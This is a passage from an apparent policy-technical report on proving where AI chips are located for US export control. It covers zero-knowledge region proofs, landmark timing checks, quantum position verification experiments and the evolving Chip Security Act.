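The operator must prove that they know a signed position in the region, which requires a stricter form of soundness than usual, called knowledge soundness. Proving only that such a signature exists would prove nothing about the chip's location, because a valid signature on a position in Tokyo exists mathematically even if nobody has ever calculated it. *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (2025) defines knowledge soundness using an extractor, a hypothetical program that can recover the hidden values from any prover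 whose proofs pass. If an operator with only a Shanghai record could prove "in Japan", the extractor would recover a signed Japanese position that the trusted source never issued, which would mean the operator had forged a signature.

The definition of zero knowledge uses a hypothetical program, called a simulator, that produces convincing proofs without the record. If nobody can tell its proofs from real ones, a real proof can't reveal anything about the record beyond the statement being proved. In Groth16, a widely used proof system, the simulator relies on a secret from the initial setup. Whoever runs the setup has to destroy that secret, because a dishonest operator could use it to fake proofs.

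Wu and colleagues explain how such a system checks a calculation without repeating it. The system first breaks the calculation into *d* multiplications, which together form an arithmetic circuit. The prover then constructs three polynomials, *L*, *R* and *O*, whose values at *x* = 1, 2, …, *d* are the left inputs, right inputs and outputs. If every multiplication is correct, *L*(*x*) × *R*(*x*) − *O*(*x*) equals zero at all those points, so it is a multiple of *t*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)…(*x* − *d*). The prover supplies the other factor, *h*(*x*), and the verifier checks that

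*L*(*s*) × *R*(*s*) − *O*(*s*) = *t*(*s*) × *h*(*s*)

at a random point *s*. Different polynomials agree at relatively few points, so a wrong calculation almost certainly fails. Encryption hides *s* from the prover, and random masking hides the calculation's private values from the verifier.

### Boxes, polygons and grid cells

The simplest region test is a bounding box, which takes four comparisons to check that the latitude and longitude are each between two limits. But a box large enough for all of Japan also contains South Korea and part of northeastern China.

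Arithmetic circuits work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so a result below zero wraps around to a huge positive number. A circuit that compares two values therefore has to prove that the result is in the expected range, usually by splitting it into bits. *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (Ootani, 2026) describes a prototype that lacked this step. It should have accepted only phones within 50 m of a point, but it accepted every test position out to 52 m, the farthest tested, because the prover could declare that the comparison had succeeded. A corrected circuit rejected every test position beyond 50 m, and the extra arithmetic raised the median proving time from 41 to 76 milliseconds.

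A polygon can follow a border more closely than a box can. To test whether a point is inside the polygon, the circuit counts the sides that a horizontal ray would cross if it ran from the point to the right. An odd number means the point is inside, because each crossing takes the ray into or out of the polygon and the ray ends outside.

Suppose a country has corners at (0, 0), (8, 0), (8, 6), (4, 2) and (0, 6), which make a rectangle with a V-shaped notch in the top. One chip is at (2, 3) and another is at (4, 3), both inside the bounding box. The table shows where each side crosses the line *y* = 3.

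| Side of the polygon | Crosses *y* = 3 at | To the right of (2, 3)? | To the right of (4, 3)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (8, 0) | Does not cross | No | No |
| (8, 0) to (8, 6) | *x* = 8 | Yes | Yes |
| (8, 6) to (4, 2) | *x* = 5 | Yes | Yes |
| (4, 2) to (0, 6) | *x* = 3 | Yes | No |
| (0, 6) to (0, 0) | *x* = 0 | No | No |
| **Crossings** | | **3, inside** | **2, outside** |

The second chip is in the notch, which belongs to a neighboring country. If a ray passes through a corner, the circuit can avoid an error by counting a side only when exactly one of its ends is above the ray.

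An ordinary program could skip sides that are too far away to matter, but a circuit performs the same steps for every point, so the computation grows with the number of sides. A detailed map of Japan's coast has many thousands of sides. BIS could draw a polygon with few sides that includes as much of Japan as possible while staying clear of every other country's land. This would be safe against false claims, although some honest operators near the edge might be unable to prove they are in Japan.

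The region can also be a list of approved cells on a grid. The circuit converts the hidden position into a cell number *c* and proves that *c* is on the list. If the approved cells are 12, 15 and 19, it only has to check that

(*c* − 12) × (*c* − 15) × (*c* − 19) = 0

This equation holds for cell 15 but not for cell 16. BIS can't tell which of the three approved cells the operator used. Faster lookup methods exist for long lists.

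### Floating-point proofs

*Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs* (Ernstberger, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prove that a hidden latitude and longitude fall in a particular cell of H3, Uber's hexagonal map of the world. A SNARK is a short proof that a verifier can check without further messages from the prover. H3 has 16 levels of detail. The coarsest covers the Earth with 122 cells, and the cells at each finer level have about one-seventh the area of those at the level before.

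Converting a position to a cell requires many trigonometric calculations, which take a lot of computation inside a circuit. Ernstberger and colleagues have the prover calculate the sines, cosines and tangents outside the circuit, which then uses a few multiplications to check that these numbers belong to the same angle. A chip scheme would also have to check that this angle matches the signed position, which would be easiest if the trusted source signed the sines and cosines.

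The results below are for Groth16 on a small cloud server. A constraint is one of the equations that the hidden numbers must satisfy.

| Version | Constraints | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized, fixed-point | 309,600 | 1.75 s |
| Single-precision floating-point | 19,500 | 0.26 s |
| Double-precision floating-point | 25,500 | 0.32 s |

An Android phone took about as long as the server for the floating-point versions. The proof is about 200 bytes and takes roughly 1.5 milliseconds to check, so BIS could check a million on one such computer in under half an hour. With another proof system, Plonk, the floating-point versions took 2.19 and 4.41 seconds.

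These times don't include checking a signature on the position. Ernstberger and colleagues estimate that checking one common kind of signature would need about 4 million constraints, some 200 times as many as the single-precision location test. If proving time grew in proportion, a proof would take nearly a minute on the same server. That would be acceptable for a chip because the operator makes the proof after the landmarks have finished their timing measurements. Signature schemes designed for these circuits need far fewer constraints.

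Ernstberger and colleagues use floating-point arithmetic because H3 does. If the circuit rounds differently from H3's software, it can put a point near the edge of a cell into the neighboring one. They tested 1,600 positions at each level of detail, concentrating on those near cell edges. The double-precision version agreed with H3 every time. The single-precision version began to make frequent errors at level 7, where cells average about 5 km², and a simple fixed-point version did so at level 3, where they average about 12,000 km².

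The circuit makes the cell public. To prove only the country, the operator would have to keep the cell hidden and prove that it is on an approved list. At level 3, a few dozen cells would cover Japan.

### STARK zone checks and rounding at a border

A STARK is another kind of proof, one that needs no secret setup. In their study of zones in Beijing, Lee and colleagues replaced the polygon calculation with a lookup in a public table. They compared three ways of filling the table:

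- The first records whether the center of each grid cell is inside the zone.
- The second, which they call voting, records whether enough of the cell's area, for instance half, is inside.
- The third records the distance from each corner of the cell to the zone's edge, as a negative number if the corner is inside the zone. The circuit estimates the distance at the hidden point from the four nearest corners.

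Suppose the left corners of a cell are 30 km inside a border and the right corners are 10 km outside it. The border then crosses the cell about three-quarters of the way from left to right. Voting would mark the whole cell as inside, so a chip in the last quarter would wrongly pass. The distance method would accept a point halfway across, which it estimates is 10 km inside the border, and reject a point 80% of the way across, which it estimates is 2 km outside.

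On a 16 × 16 grid with cells about 125 m wide, the distance method was right for about 61% of 4,000 random points and voting for about 1%. A point counted as correct only if the method got all 1,052 zones right, which is why the scores are low. A country claim involves only one region, so it should be far more accurate. Checking a proof took about 1.4 times as long with the distance method as with voting. The grid's resolution hardly affected checking time, but the time to make a proof rose steeply on finer grids. The software was an unoptimized research prototype, so its speed is weak evidence of what a deployed system could achieve.

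A single accuracy figure combines two errors that need to be separated at a border: accepting a false claim and rejecting an honest one. A verifier can avoid accepting false claims by requiring a margin. If the table contains exact distances on a flat map, the estimate can be wrong by at most 0.71 times the width of a cell, because moving 1 km changes the distance to the border by at most 1 km. With cells 10 km wide, BIS could require an estimate of at least 7.1 km inside the border. It would then reject every point outside the country and still accept every honest site more than about 14 km inside. A country as small as Singapore would need much smaller cells.

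Floating-point rounding is a much smaller problem. Single precision can shift a longitude in Japan by about a meter, which matters only for a site almost on the border. The signed position is usually far less certain than that, because a timing measurement places the chip somewhere in a circle that may be hundreds of kilometers wide. The proof therefore has to show that the whole circle, not only its center, lies inside the permitted region.

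### Binding the proof to one chip and one check

A proof that some hidden position is in Japan doesn't show which chip is there or when anyone measured the position. Ootani studied this problem in an app that lets users unlock digital items by proving they are near a certain place. When several items share a location, a basic proximity proof for one also works for the others.

On its own, a fresh random challenge in the proof prevents one item's proof from being used for another only if each item has a different challenge. To save time, a server might use the same challenge for every item for a minute. Ootani tested this with up to 20 items at one venue, submitting each item's proof for all the others. All 380 attempts succeeded, but none did when the proof also identified the item.

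Sending the item's name alongside the proof is not enough, even if the server signs the name, because a cheat can request a new signed name and attach it to an old proof. Ootani also built a version in which the server recorded which challenge belonged to which item. Without one of its checks, this version passed its functional tests but still accepted transferred proofs. Putting the item's identity, the rules in force, the time window and the challenge into the proof itself added no measurable proving time.

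For an AI chip, the corresponding details are as follows.

| Detail in the proof | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Chip identity | One chip in Osaka could provide proofs for 999 chips in Shanghai |
| Time of measurement | A measurement could still count after the chip had moved |
| Fresh challenge from BIS | The operator could send a copy of an old proof |
| Version of the region | An old list could clear a chip in a country that BIS had since removed |

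In a chip scheme, the trusted source also has to sign the chip's identity and the time together with the position, and the circuit has to check that they match the identity and time BIS sees. Otherwise, the operator could take the signed record for a chip in Osaka and make a new, valid proof labeled with the identity of a chip in Shanghai. Ootani's app doesn't connect its labels to the hidden coordinates, because users supply their own coordinates and can make a new proof for any item.

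### An illustrative proof for landmark timings

The following scheme proves that a chip is not in China. It is an illustration built from published parts, not an existing product. BIS publishes a version-numbered list of approved landmarks, with each landmark's public key and RTT cutoff.

1. BIS sends the operator a fresh challenge for the chip.
2. Several landmarks time the chip's replies. Each signs a record containing the chip's identity, the time, BIS's challenge and the shortest RTT.
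3. The operator chooses a record in which the RTT is below that landmark's cutoff.
4. The operator proves that it knows a record with a valid signature from some landmark on the list, that the RTT is below the cutoff for the same landmark, and that the chip, time and challenge are the ones BIS asked about.
5. BIS checks the proof without seeing the record, the RTT or the landmark's name.

The readings for the chip near Kulai in Johor might look like this. The cutoffs are approximate and assume signals travel at fiber speed. The RTTs again assume cables twice as long as the straight-line distance, plus 0.55 ms for the equipment.

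| Landmark | RTT | Cutoff for "not in China" |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1.55 ms | 19.5 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 6 ms | 18.5 ms |
| Jakarta | 19.5 ms | 27 ms |

The operator can use any of the three records. If BIS saw the Singapore record, it would know that the chip was within 155 km of that landmark. The proof reveals only that the chip is within 1,950 km of Singapore, 1,850 km of Kuala Lumpur or 2,700 km of Jakarta.

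BIS sets the cutoffs in advance, so the proof needs no map. The circuit only has to compare two whole numbers, check a signature and look up a landmark on the list. TUM (2025), the university where several of the floating-point researchers work, suggests that their circuits could also help verify physical measurements. Floating-point circuits might be useful for claims that depend on the overlap of several circles, but comparing one RTT with one cutoff doesn't require them.

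If BIS thinks one landmark might falsify its records, it can require two qualifying records. The circuit then has to check that they come from different landmarks, and the signature checks take twice as much computation.

### Who still sees the site

The proof hides the site from BIS, but other parties can still learn about it:

- The landmark companies see the RTTs and the network address of the chip or its relay.
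- The operator's internet provider knows where the connection ends.
- Anyone who calculates the proof for the operator sees the signed records. The operator can avoid this by using its own computer, since even a phone could run Ernstberger and colleagues' location test.
- BIS sees the chip's identity, the time and the version of the list, as well as any clues outside the proof, such as the network address that sent it.

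BIS and a landmark company could also combine their records. The proof gives BIS the chip's identity and the time, and the company can look up the RTT its landmark measured for that chip. Zero knowledge can't prevent this, because the company had the RTT before the operator made the proof. Hiding the position from the landmarks requires a different kind of measurement, such as the one in *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026), whose position proofs are zero-knowledge over a region.

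### Valid proofs of false positions

The main objection to region proofs is that they do not show that the signed position is true. Ootani notes that a proximity proof built on false GPS coordinates is still valid. Ernstberger and colleagues acknowledge the same problem and suggest three sources of authentic positions: reports from Apple's Find My network, Galileo's authenticated messages, and an online location service whose answer a third party has verified. They do not solve the case in which an accomplice receives the Galileo signals elsewhere and forwards them to the prover.

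Landmark timings can detect that kind of relay, but with a copied key or a dishonest landmark, the operator could still make a valid proof of a false claim.

Independent checks can help detect false data. In Tsao, Yang and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2021), a ride-hailing company commits to its trip data and then uses zero-knowledge proofs to answer a city's questions about it. Because the company might commit to false data, the protocol also compares the data with reports from riders and measurements from roadside sensors. The protocol assumes that riders and drivers are honest. BIS could similarly inspect a small random sample of chips, but it would learn their addresses.

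Hiding the measurements also makes some errors harder to find. BIS could no longer see a sudden change in a chip's RTT. If it discovered that the Singapore landmark had been signing false times, it couldn't tell which proofs had relied on that landmark. It would have to remove Singapore from the list and ask every operator for a new proof. The operator in Johor could use its Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta record instead. If the false times had come from the Hanoi landmark, nearby operators might have no other landmark close enough.

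A region proof is meant to limit who learns the position, not to authenticate it. BIS gets the same assurance as if it had checked the signature and the RTT on one qualifying record itself, but it doesn't have to store the record. This could reassure a wary host state, and it would limit what a break-in at BIS could expose. It does little for an operator who trusts BIS but worries about the landmark companies.

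BIS may learn almost as little from a simpler method. Each landmark could sign only a pass, without the RTT, and every operator in the country could use the same landmark so that its name doesn't reveal the site. A zero-knowledge proof seems worth the extra complexity when the choice of landmark would reveal the site, or when the claim depends on readings from several landmarks that shouldn't have access to each other's results.

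## Hiding the position from those who measure it

A zero-knowledge region proof can hide a chip's position from BIS, but the landmark companies still know how long the chip took to reply. *Private Proofs of When and Where*, by Uma Girish and five colleagues, describes a protocol that hides the position even from the parties taking the measurements. One use they suggest is enforcing export controls, for example by proving that a GPU is running in a US data center.

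The protocol adds privacy to an existing method of position verification, in which several verifiers use timing to check that a prover is at a given place. It is therefore no more secure than that method, and cryptographers proved in 2009 that position verification has a weakness.

### Two accomplices on a line

Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) asked in *Position Based Cryptography* whether a person's location could be their only credential, as when a customer trusts a bank teller because she is standing behind the bank's bulletproof window. They proved that a protocol using ordinary (classical) messages can't make this secure against several cheats who work together, even with unbreakable encryption.

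Suppose two verifiers are at the ends of a straight line 1,200 km long, and signals travel at 300 km per millisecond. A prover claims to be at the midpoint. Each verifier sends a random message, and the prover has to combine the two messages into an answer and send it to both verifiers. In fact, two accomplices are 300 km and 900 km along the line, and nobody is at the midpoint.

| Time | Honest prover at 600 km | Accomplices at 300 km and 900 km |
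|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The verifiers send their messages | The verifiers send their messages |
| 1 ms | Nothing yet | Each accomplice copies the message from the nearer verifier and forwards it to the other accomplice |
| 2 ms | Gets both messages and sends the answer | The forwarded copies cross |
| 3 ms | The answer is on its way | Each accomplice has both messages and sends the answer to the nearer verifier |
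| 4 ms | The answer reaches both verifiers | The answer reaches both verifiers |

The verifiers can't distinguish the two cases. The attack works as long as there is an accomplice on each side of the claimed position. The answer to the eastern verifier depends on the western verifier's message, which has to travel the whole line whether or not it stops at the midpoint, so an honest answer can't arrive before the eastern accomplice's. The same is true in the other direction. If the protocol requires the prover to make random choices, the accomplices can agree on them beforehand.

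A cheat working alone would fail. From 300 km, it would get the eastern message at 3 ms, and its answer would reach the eastern verifier at 6 ms, 2 ms late.

Landmark checks are still useful despite this result, because a fast reply to a fresh random number has to come from something near the landmark, however many accomplices there are. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the area classical timing can secure against colluding cheats always includes the verifiers. Such an area is often good enough for a country claim, because the landmarks can be inside the country. The attack matters more when the claim depends on the overlap of several landmarks' circles, since a different accomplice could answer each landmark.

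### Secret keys and limited storage

The proof assumes that anyone who has both messages can work out the answer. That assumption fails if the answer also depends on a secret key. *Quantum Tagging for Tags Containing Secret Classical Data* (Kent, 2010) shows this for a small device, or tag, that shares a long random key with its verifiers. The key is divided into blocks of four bits. In each round, the tag receives one random bit from each side, and the two bits together select which of the four key bits it sends back. The tag never releases the other three.

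An accomplice without the tag has to guess each reply and is right half the time, so it passes 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. Moving the tag doesn't help either. If the cheater waits for both bits to reach the tag's new position, at least one reply is late. If the cheater gives the tag a guessed bit early, the tag may release the wrong key bit and will then never release the right one.

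Kent's tag uses up its key as it answers challenges. Kent proposed replenishing the key by quantum key distribution, which uses quantum signals to create shared secrets. An AI chip could avoid the need to replenish a key by signing each challenge with its attestation key, as in the landmark schemes, if relying on the security of ordinary signatures is acceptable.

A chip with an unextractable key therefore avoids the 2009 result in much the same way. The comparison is imperfect because Kent assumes the tag can keep secrets as well as the verifiers' own laboratories can, while an AI chip is in its owner's possession. If the owner copies the key into several devices, the attack on the line works again.

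Chandran and colleagues proposed a different solution, in which the verifiers send more information than the cheats can store. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues (2010), in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography*, considered this assumption hard to justify in practice. According to *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017), the security proofs also required that a cheat could not compute joint functions of its inputs. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a smuggler who owns a data center.

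### A message that nobody can copy

The accomplices on the line succeed by copying a message and forwarding it. They can't do this with a qubit, the quantum version of a bit. For example, a single photon's polarization can carry a 0 or a 1 in either of two settings, called bases. Measuring the photon in the basis used to encode the bit gives the bit, but measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the original.

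In the simplest quantum check, one verifier sends a qubit and the other sends the basis for measuring it. An accomplice who gets the qubit first must keep it or forward it, and either choice makes the answer to one verifier late or unreliable. Buhrman and colleagues proved that such cheats pass each round with probability at most about 0.89. Their chance of passing 100 rounds in a row is therefore less than 1 in 100,000.

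The proof holds only if the accomplices share no entanglement, a link between particles that lets someone transfer a qubit's state to a distant particle. With entanglement, one accomplice can transfer, or teleport, the qubit's state to the one who knows the basis. Teleportation garbles the state, and only the sender knows how to correct it, but the receiver can measure the garbled qubit immediately. The two then swap the result and the correction in one simultaneous exchange, as they did with the copied messages, and both answer on time.

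Buhrman and colleagues extended this into an attack on every possible quantum scheme. It may need an enormous amount of entanglement, so the practical question is how much a scheme can force the cheats to use. Bluhm, Christandl and Speelman (2021), in *A single-qubit position verification protocol that is secure against multi-qubit attacks*, showed that longer classical messages can raise this amount while the honest prover still handles only one qubit. Their protocol, called f-BB84, works like this:

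1. The verifiers agree on two random strings of *n* bits, *x* and *y*, and a random bit *b*.
2. They put the strings into a public function *f*, which gives 0 or 1, and encode *b* in a qubit using the basis that this result selects.
3. One verifier sends *x* and the qubit, and the other sends *y*, so that everything reaches the claimed position together.
4. The prover calculates *f*(*x*, *y*), measures the qubit in that basis and sends the result to both verifiers.
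5. The verifiers check that both results equal *b* and arrived on time, then repeat the exchange.

Each accomplice has only one of the strings when it first has to act, so neither knows the basis. For a randomly chosen function and strings of *n* bits, Bluhm and colleagues proved security against accomplices with up to *n*/2 − 5 qubits each, or 45 qubits for 100-bit strings. But the prover would have to look up the basis in a table of 2²⁰⁰ entries, which is impossible to store.

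The inner product is easy to calculate but has a much weaker guarantee of log(*n*)/2 − 5 qubits. If the logarithm is to base 2, the strings must be 4,096 bits long to guarantee security against accomplices with one qubit each. Bluhm and colleagues could prove only these figures, but real attacks may be much harder, since the best general one needs about 2ⁿ entangled pairs.

The qubit can travel slowly, so the photon carrying it could go through ordinary fiber. Only the strings and the answer have to move at close to the speed of light.

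### Experiments from 195 meters to 2 kilometers

*Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons* (2025) reported first results from a laboratory in Leiden. In 2026, two other groups reported complete demonstrations.

Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China put verifiers about 2 km apart with the prover between them (*Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, 2026). They used weak laser pulses instead of single photons and sent the classical strings through hollow-core fiber. The prover's equipment added at most 247.8 nanoseconds of delay, which limited its position to a range of 74.3 m. Each trial had 10 million rounds and took about five seconds, and the prover passed all five.

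Fan-Yuan and colleagues used a random function with a 40-bit input, 20 bits from each verifier, which filled a terabit of memory. By Bluhm and colleagues' formula, this protects against attackers who each have five qubits per round. Protecting against each additional qubit would take 16 times as much memory, because each verifier's input would need two more bits. Still, Fan-Yuan and colleagues estimate that an attack at two million rounds per second would need at least 10 million perfect entangled pairs per second, over a hundred times what current technology can distribute. Few chip smugglers are likely to have even a modest version of the equipment needed.

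Kavuri and colleagues, several of them at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used verifiers 195 m apart. Their method doesn't require anyone to trust the quantum hardware. A verifier and the prover measure pairs of entangled photons and look for correlations that only quantum devices could produce. The prover passed 326 of 335 runs, and the method confined it to a volume 4.53 times smaller than a classical check with the same delays could have. However, the security result covers only cheats with at most 1/250 of the entanglement that the experiment's own photon source produced in each trial. Two pairs like those from the source would be enough to break this version, though longer challenges would make the attack harder.

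Distance is a problem for any scheme that sends photons to the prover. Fan-Yuan and colleagues note that the single-photon protocol they started from can lose at most half its photons. In the ultra-low-loss fiber they used, 21 km would lose that many even if the detectors lost none. Kavuri and colleagues argue that a network could overcome this by first confirming which photon pairs arrived and only then starting the timed exchange.

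*Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games* (Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty, 2026) proposes keeping all the quantum equipment at the prover's end. The verifiers send ordinary messages to several quantum devices, which could all be in one data center. The devices play a game in which they must give suitably matched answers without communicating, and entanglement lets them score higher than they otherwise could. A high score shows that an accomplice elsewhere could not have predicted a device's answer. Kon and colleagues suggest using this to show that data is stored in a required region, and say that existing laboratory equipment could run the simplest version. They give a security proof but have not yet run the experiment.

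### Committing to a hidden position

All of these checks reveal the position they verify. Girish and colleagues hide it by having the prover answer for every place where it might be:

1. The prover chooses an encryption key and sends the verifiers a commitment to it.
2. The verifiers run a separate position check for each candidate point, with different challenges for each.
3. The prover answers the check for its true position and encrypts the answer. For every other point, it encrypts a dummy message and times it to reach each verifier exactly when an answer from that point would.
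4. The verifiers record the encrypted messages and their arrival times.
5. The prover later proves in zero knowledge that the committed key decrypts exactly one correct, punctual answer, and that this answer belongs to a point in the permitted region.

Girish and colleagues call the first four steps a position commitment. It never gives the verifiers a position to sign, unlike a region proof that uses a position somebody has already measured and signed.

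Suppose two verifiers are 1,800 km apart with five possible data centers on the line between them. A border crosses the line at 750 km, and the permitted country is east of it. The chip is at 1,200 km. Each site's two challenges meet at that site, at the same moment for all five sites. The table gives arrival times in milliseconds after that moment.

| Site | In the permitted country? | Answer due at western verifier | Answer due at eastern verifier | What the prover encrypts |
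|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km | No | 1 ms | 5 ms | Dummy |
| 600 km | No | 2 ms | 4 ms | Dummy |
| 900 km | Yes | 3 ms | 3 ms | Dummy |
| 1,200 km | Yes | 4 ms | 2 ms | Correct answer |
| 1,500 km | Yes | 5 ms | 1 ms | Dummy |

Each verifier receives an encrypted message at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 ms, and would receive the same pattern from a chip at any of the other sites. To keep to this schedule, the prover has to send the western verifier's dummy for the 300 km site 3 ms before its own challenges arrive, which it can do because a dummy contains no answer to them.

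The final proof shows that the correct answer is for a site at 900, 1,200 or 1,500 km, without revealing which. A chip at 600 km would need a correct answer for one of those three sites, but even for the nearest, at 900 km, its answer would reach the eastern verifier at 5 ms instead of 3. The owner also couldn't send nonsense on time and later pick a key that decrypts it to the right answer, because it had to commit to the key at the start.

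The prover can choose which statement to prove after committing to its position. Girish and colleagues give the example of a person who commits to their position throughout the day and opens part of the record in court if they need an alibi. A data-center operator could similarly keep a private record of its chips' positions and prove that they were in Malaysia, or not in China, only when BIS asked.

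### What the theorem guarantees

In their main theorem, Girish and colleagues start with a position check that is secure against cheats who share at most *E* entangled qubits. They use it to build a private check, for any finite set of positions, that is secure against cheats who share at most *E*/2 entangled qubits. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but too hard to reverse even with a quantum computer.

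The halving comes from the method of proof. The proof shows that anyone who could cheat the private protocol could also cheat the original check, if given the quantum state that the cheats hold just after committing to the key. That state can contain twice as much entanglement as they started with. A limit of 40 qubits therefore becomes 20, although this doesn't mean that anybody knows an attack that needs only 21.

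The bound on a cheat's chance of success also grows in proportion to the number of candidate points. Fan-Yuan and colleagues set this bound at five in ten billion for their experiment. With one candidate point for every square kilometer of Malaysia and the same bound at each point, the bound for the private version would be about one in 6,000, though more rounds could lower it.

For AI chips, the classical version may be the most useful. Girish and colleagues point out that ordinary timing is secure against a single cheater, and their method turns it into a private location proof that needs no quantum equipment. An unextractable key comes close to guaranteeing that there is only one cheater, because accomplices who lack the key can only relay messages. Their protocol has no device keys, so someone would need to extend it and prove the extension secure. The prover would have to put the chip's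 signature inside the encrypted answer, and the final proof would have to check that signature.

If the permitted region is a circle around a landmark, or the overlap of several circles, padding every reply to the same total time is a simpler way to hide the site than using position commitments. Position commitments are more useful for irregular regions, such as a country with a deep notch in its border.

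### Which member of the group was there

Position verification proves only that at least one member of a group was at the claimed place. This is a serious limitation for chips, because a smuggler can easily rent a computer in Japan. If that computer has a copy of the chip's key, it would pass even a perfect quantum check.

Quantum messages don't remove the need for tamper-resistant hardware. They prevent accomplices on either side of a place from pretending to be there, but if the claim is only that a chip is in a certain country, the accomplices can be anywhere in that country. Similarly, Kon and colleagues' method would show that certain quantum devices were in a data center, but not that the AI chips were next to them.

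Girish and colleagues suggest giving the prover a quantum state that it needs for signing and cannot copy. A valid signature might then show where that state was. They acknowledge that the state's location is hard even to define, since someone could spread a quantum state over several places using an error-correcting code.

### A message sent to one place only

The privacy guarantee covers only semi-honest verifiers, which follow the protocol but try to learn more from what they see. Girish and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for cell towers, because cheating would disrupt service for many customers. That reason is weaker for a landmark company with a few dozen data centers to check, because fewer customers would notice cheating.

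Dishonest verifiers can find the prover by choosing where to send their challenges. In the example with five sites, they could send challenges only to the site at 1,200 km, and if the prover completed the proof, they would know it was there. They could also leave out one site and see whether the proof failed. If they left out half of the remaining sites each time, they would find the right one in a few checks.

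The prover can't detect this because it sees only the messages that reach its own position. Encryption doesn't help either, since the verifiers learn the position from whether the proof succeeds.

Girish and colleagues conjecture that a protocol could resist dishonest verifiers if the verifiers only need to send broadcasts, which go out in every direction, and the prover can recognize and ignore messages aimed in one direction. The f-BB84 protocol doesn't qualify, because a verifier can't broadcast a qubit. They also suggest using many more verifiers than necessary. If most were honest, the prover could choose at random which ones to listen to, and neighboring verifiers could check the timing of each other's broadcasts.

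### What would have to change for data centers

On a fiber network, nearly every message goes to a particular address, so a chip that ignored directional messages would ignore almost everything. Landmarks could instead publish a signed stream of challenges for all operators, who could compare their copies afterwards. This would expose a landmark that sent different challenges to different operators, but a landmark could still delay the stream to one operator. Radio fits the conjecture better, and Girish and colleagues' method allows the verifiers to be moving satellites. The data center would then need an antenna and a way to reply.

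Encryption hides which answer is real, but the real answer and the dummies all come from the same network address, so operators would still need relays.

The model assumes exact clocks, instant calculation, and signals that all travel in straight lines at one speed. In a real network, indirect cables and signing time would delay the correct answer, while the prover could send the dummies early enough to arrive exactly on schedule. A verifier could then identify the correct answer because it arrived late. To prevent this, the verifiers would have to allow the same extra time for every site, and the prover would have to delay its dummies by a matching amount.

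That allowance also makes the position less precise. If routers and the host computer add 0.5 ms, the 74.3 m range in Fan-Yuan and colleagues' experiment becomes 150 km, before counting any detours. Kavuri and colleagues expect even hollow-core fiber to be unsuitable for precise checks in most places, because buried cables rarely run straight. They recommend laser or radio links with a clear line of sight, but an operator who wanted to keep its site secret would have trouble hiding a laser pointed at the building.

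Computation should be less of an obstacle. In an optimized version of Girish and colleagues' protocol, each verifier broadcasts a new random string at every time step and the prover sends one encrypted message back to each, so the work per step doesn't grow with the number of candidate points. This version requires a check with classical challenges. The single-cheat version could provide one, but quantum protection would be harder to add. Kon and colleagues' scheme has classical challenges, but its proof covers many rounds in sequence, and Girish and colleagues' theorem requires a one-round check.

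A classical protocol that relies on the chip's key therefore seems the most realistic option for data centers. It could work for a chip in Johor that has to prove it is not in China, because there are several milliseconds to spare for relays and matching delays, while the chip near Hanoi has little or no time to spare.

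## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over location mandates, 2025–2026

The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would make the Commerce Department require some means of detecting smuggled AI chips. Congress had not passed it by December 3, 2026. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times since May 2025, shifting its focus from where a chip is to whether it has gone somewhere forbidden. Answering the latter takes only coarse information, so an operator could in principle do it without revealing its address.

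### The May 2025 bill

Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 3447 on May 15, 2025, with seven cosponsors, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The eight sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats. Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate companion, S. 1705, according to *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action.

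AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the House text, gives Commerce 180 days after enactment to require "location verification" on every covered chip before export. The bill doesn't specify how precisely the location must be measured or who would measure it. It also requires license holders to tell BIS promptly if they have credible information that a chip is somewhere other than the location in the license application, is with a different user, or has been tampered with. If the application named a building in Osaka, an exporter that learned the chips had moved to Tokyo would have to report it, even though they had never left Japan.

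The bill also required Commerce to study stronger measures within a year, including ways to check what work a chip was doing and to change how smuggled chips functioned. Commerce then had to require any measures it found appropriate. It had to prioritize confidentiality for these later measures, but not for the first location checks.

### Audits, certifications and landmark pings

A proposed replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), is dated July 15. It kept location verification, extended the deadline to one year, and listed mechanisms that would count:

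- Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- Periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiaries, that all the chips are accounted for. Commerce must first find that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them.
- Pings from a "trusted" landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
- Other methods that Commerce decides can locate a chip with significant confidence.

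An auditor learns the chip's address, while a certification reveals nothing about the site but depends on the company's word. Later versions call the certification an "attestation", although it is a company's statement and not a signature made by a chip. The draft left open who would run the landmark servers and who would have to trust them.

The July draft removed the two most intrusive items from the list of measures for Commerce to study. It also added a clause saying that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require location hardware, kill switches (which shut a chip down remotely) or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area).

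Under the clause, the Act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it also does not forbid Commerce from requiring one under its other powers. The June 2026 version keeps this wording and separately preserves Commerce's other enforcement authority. An outright prohibition would do much more to reassure a customer who fears remote shutdown.

### From location to diversion

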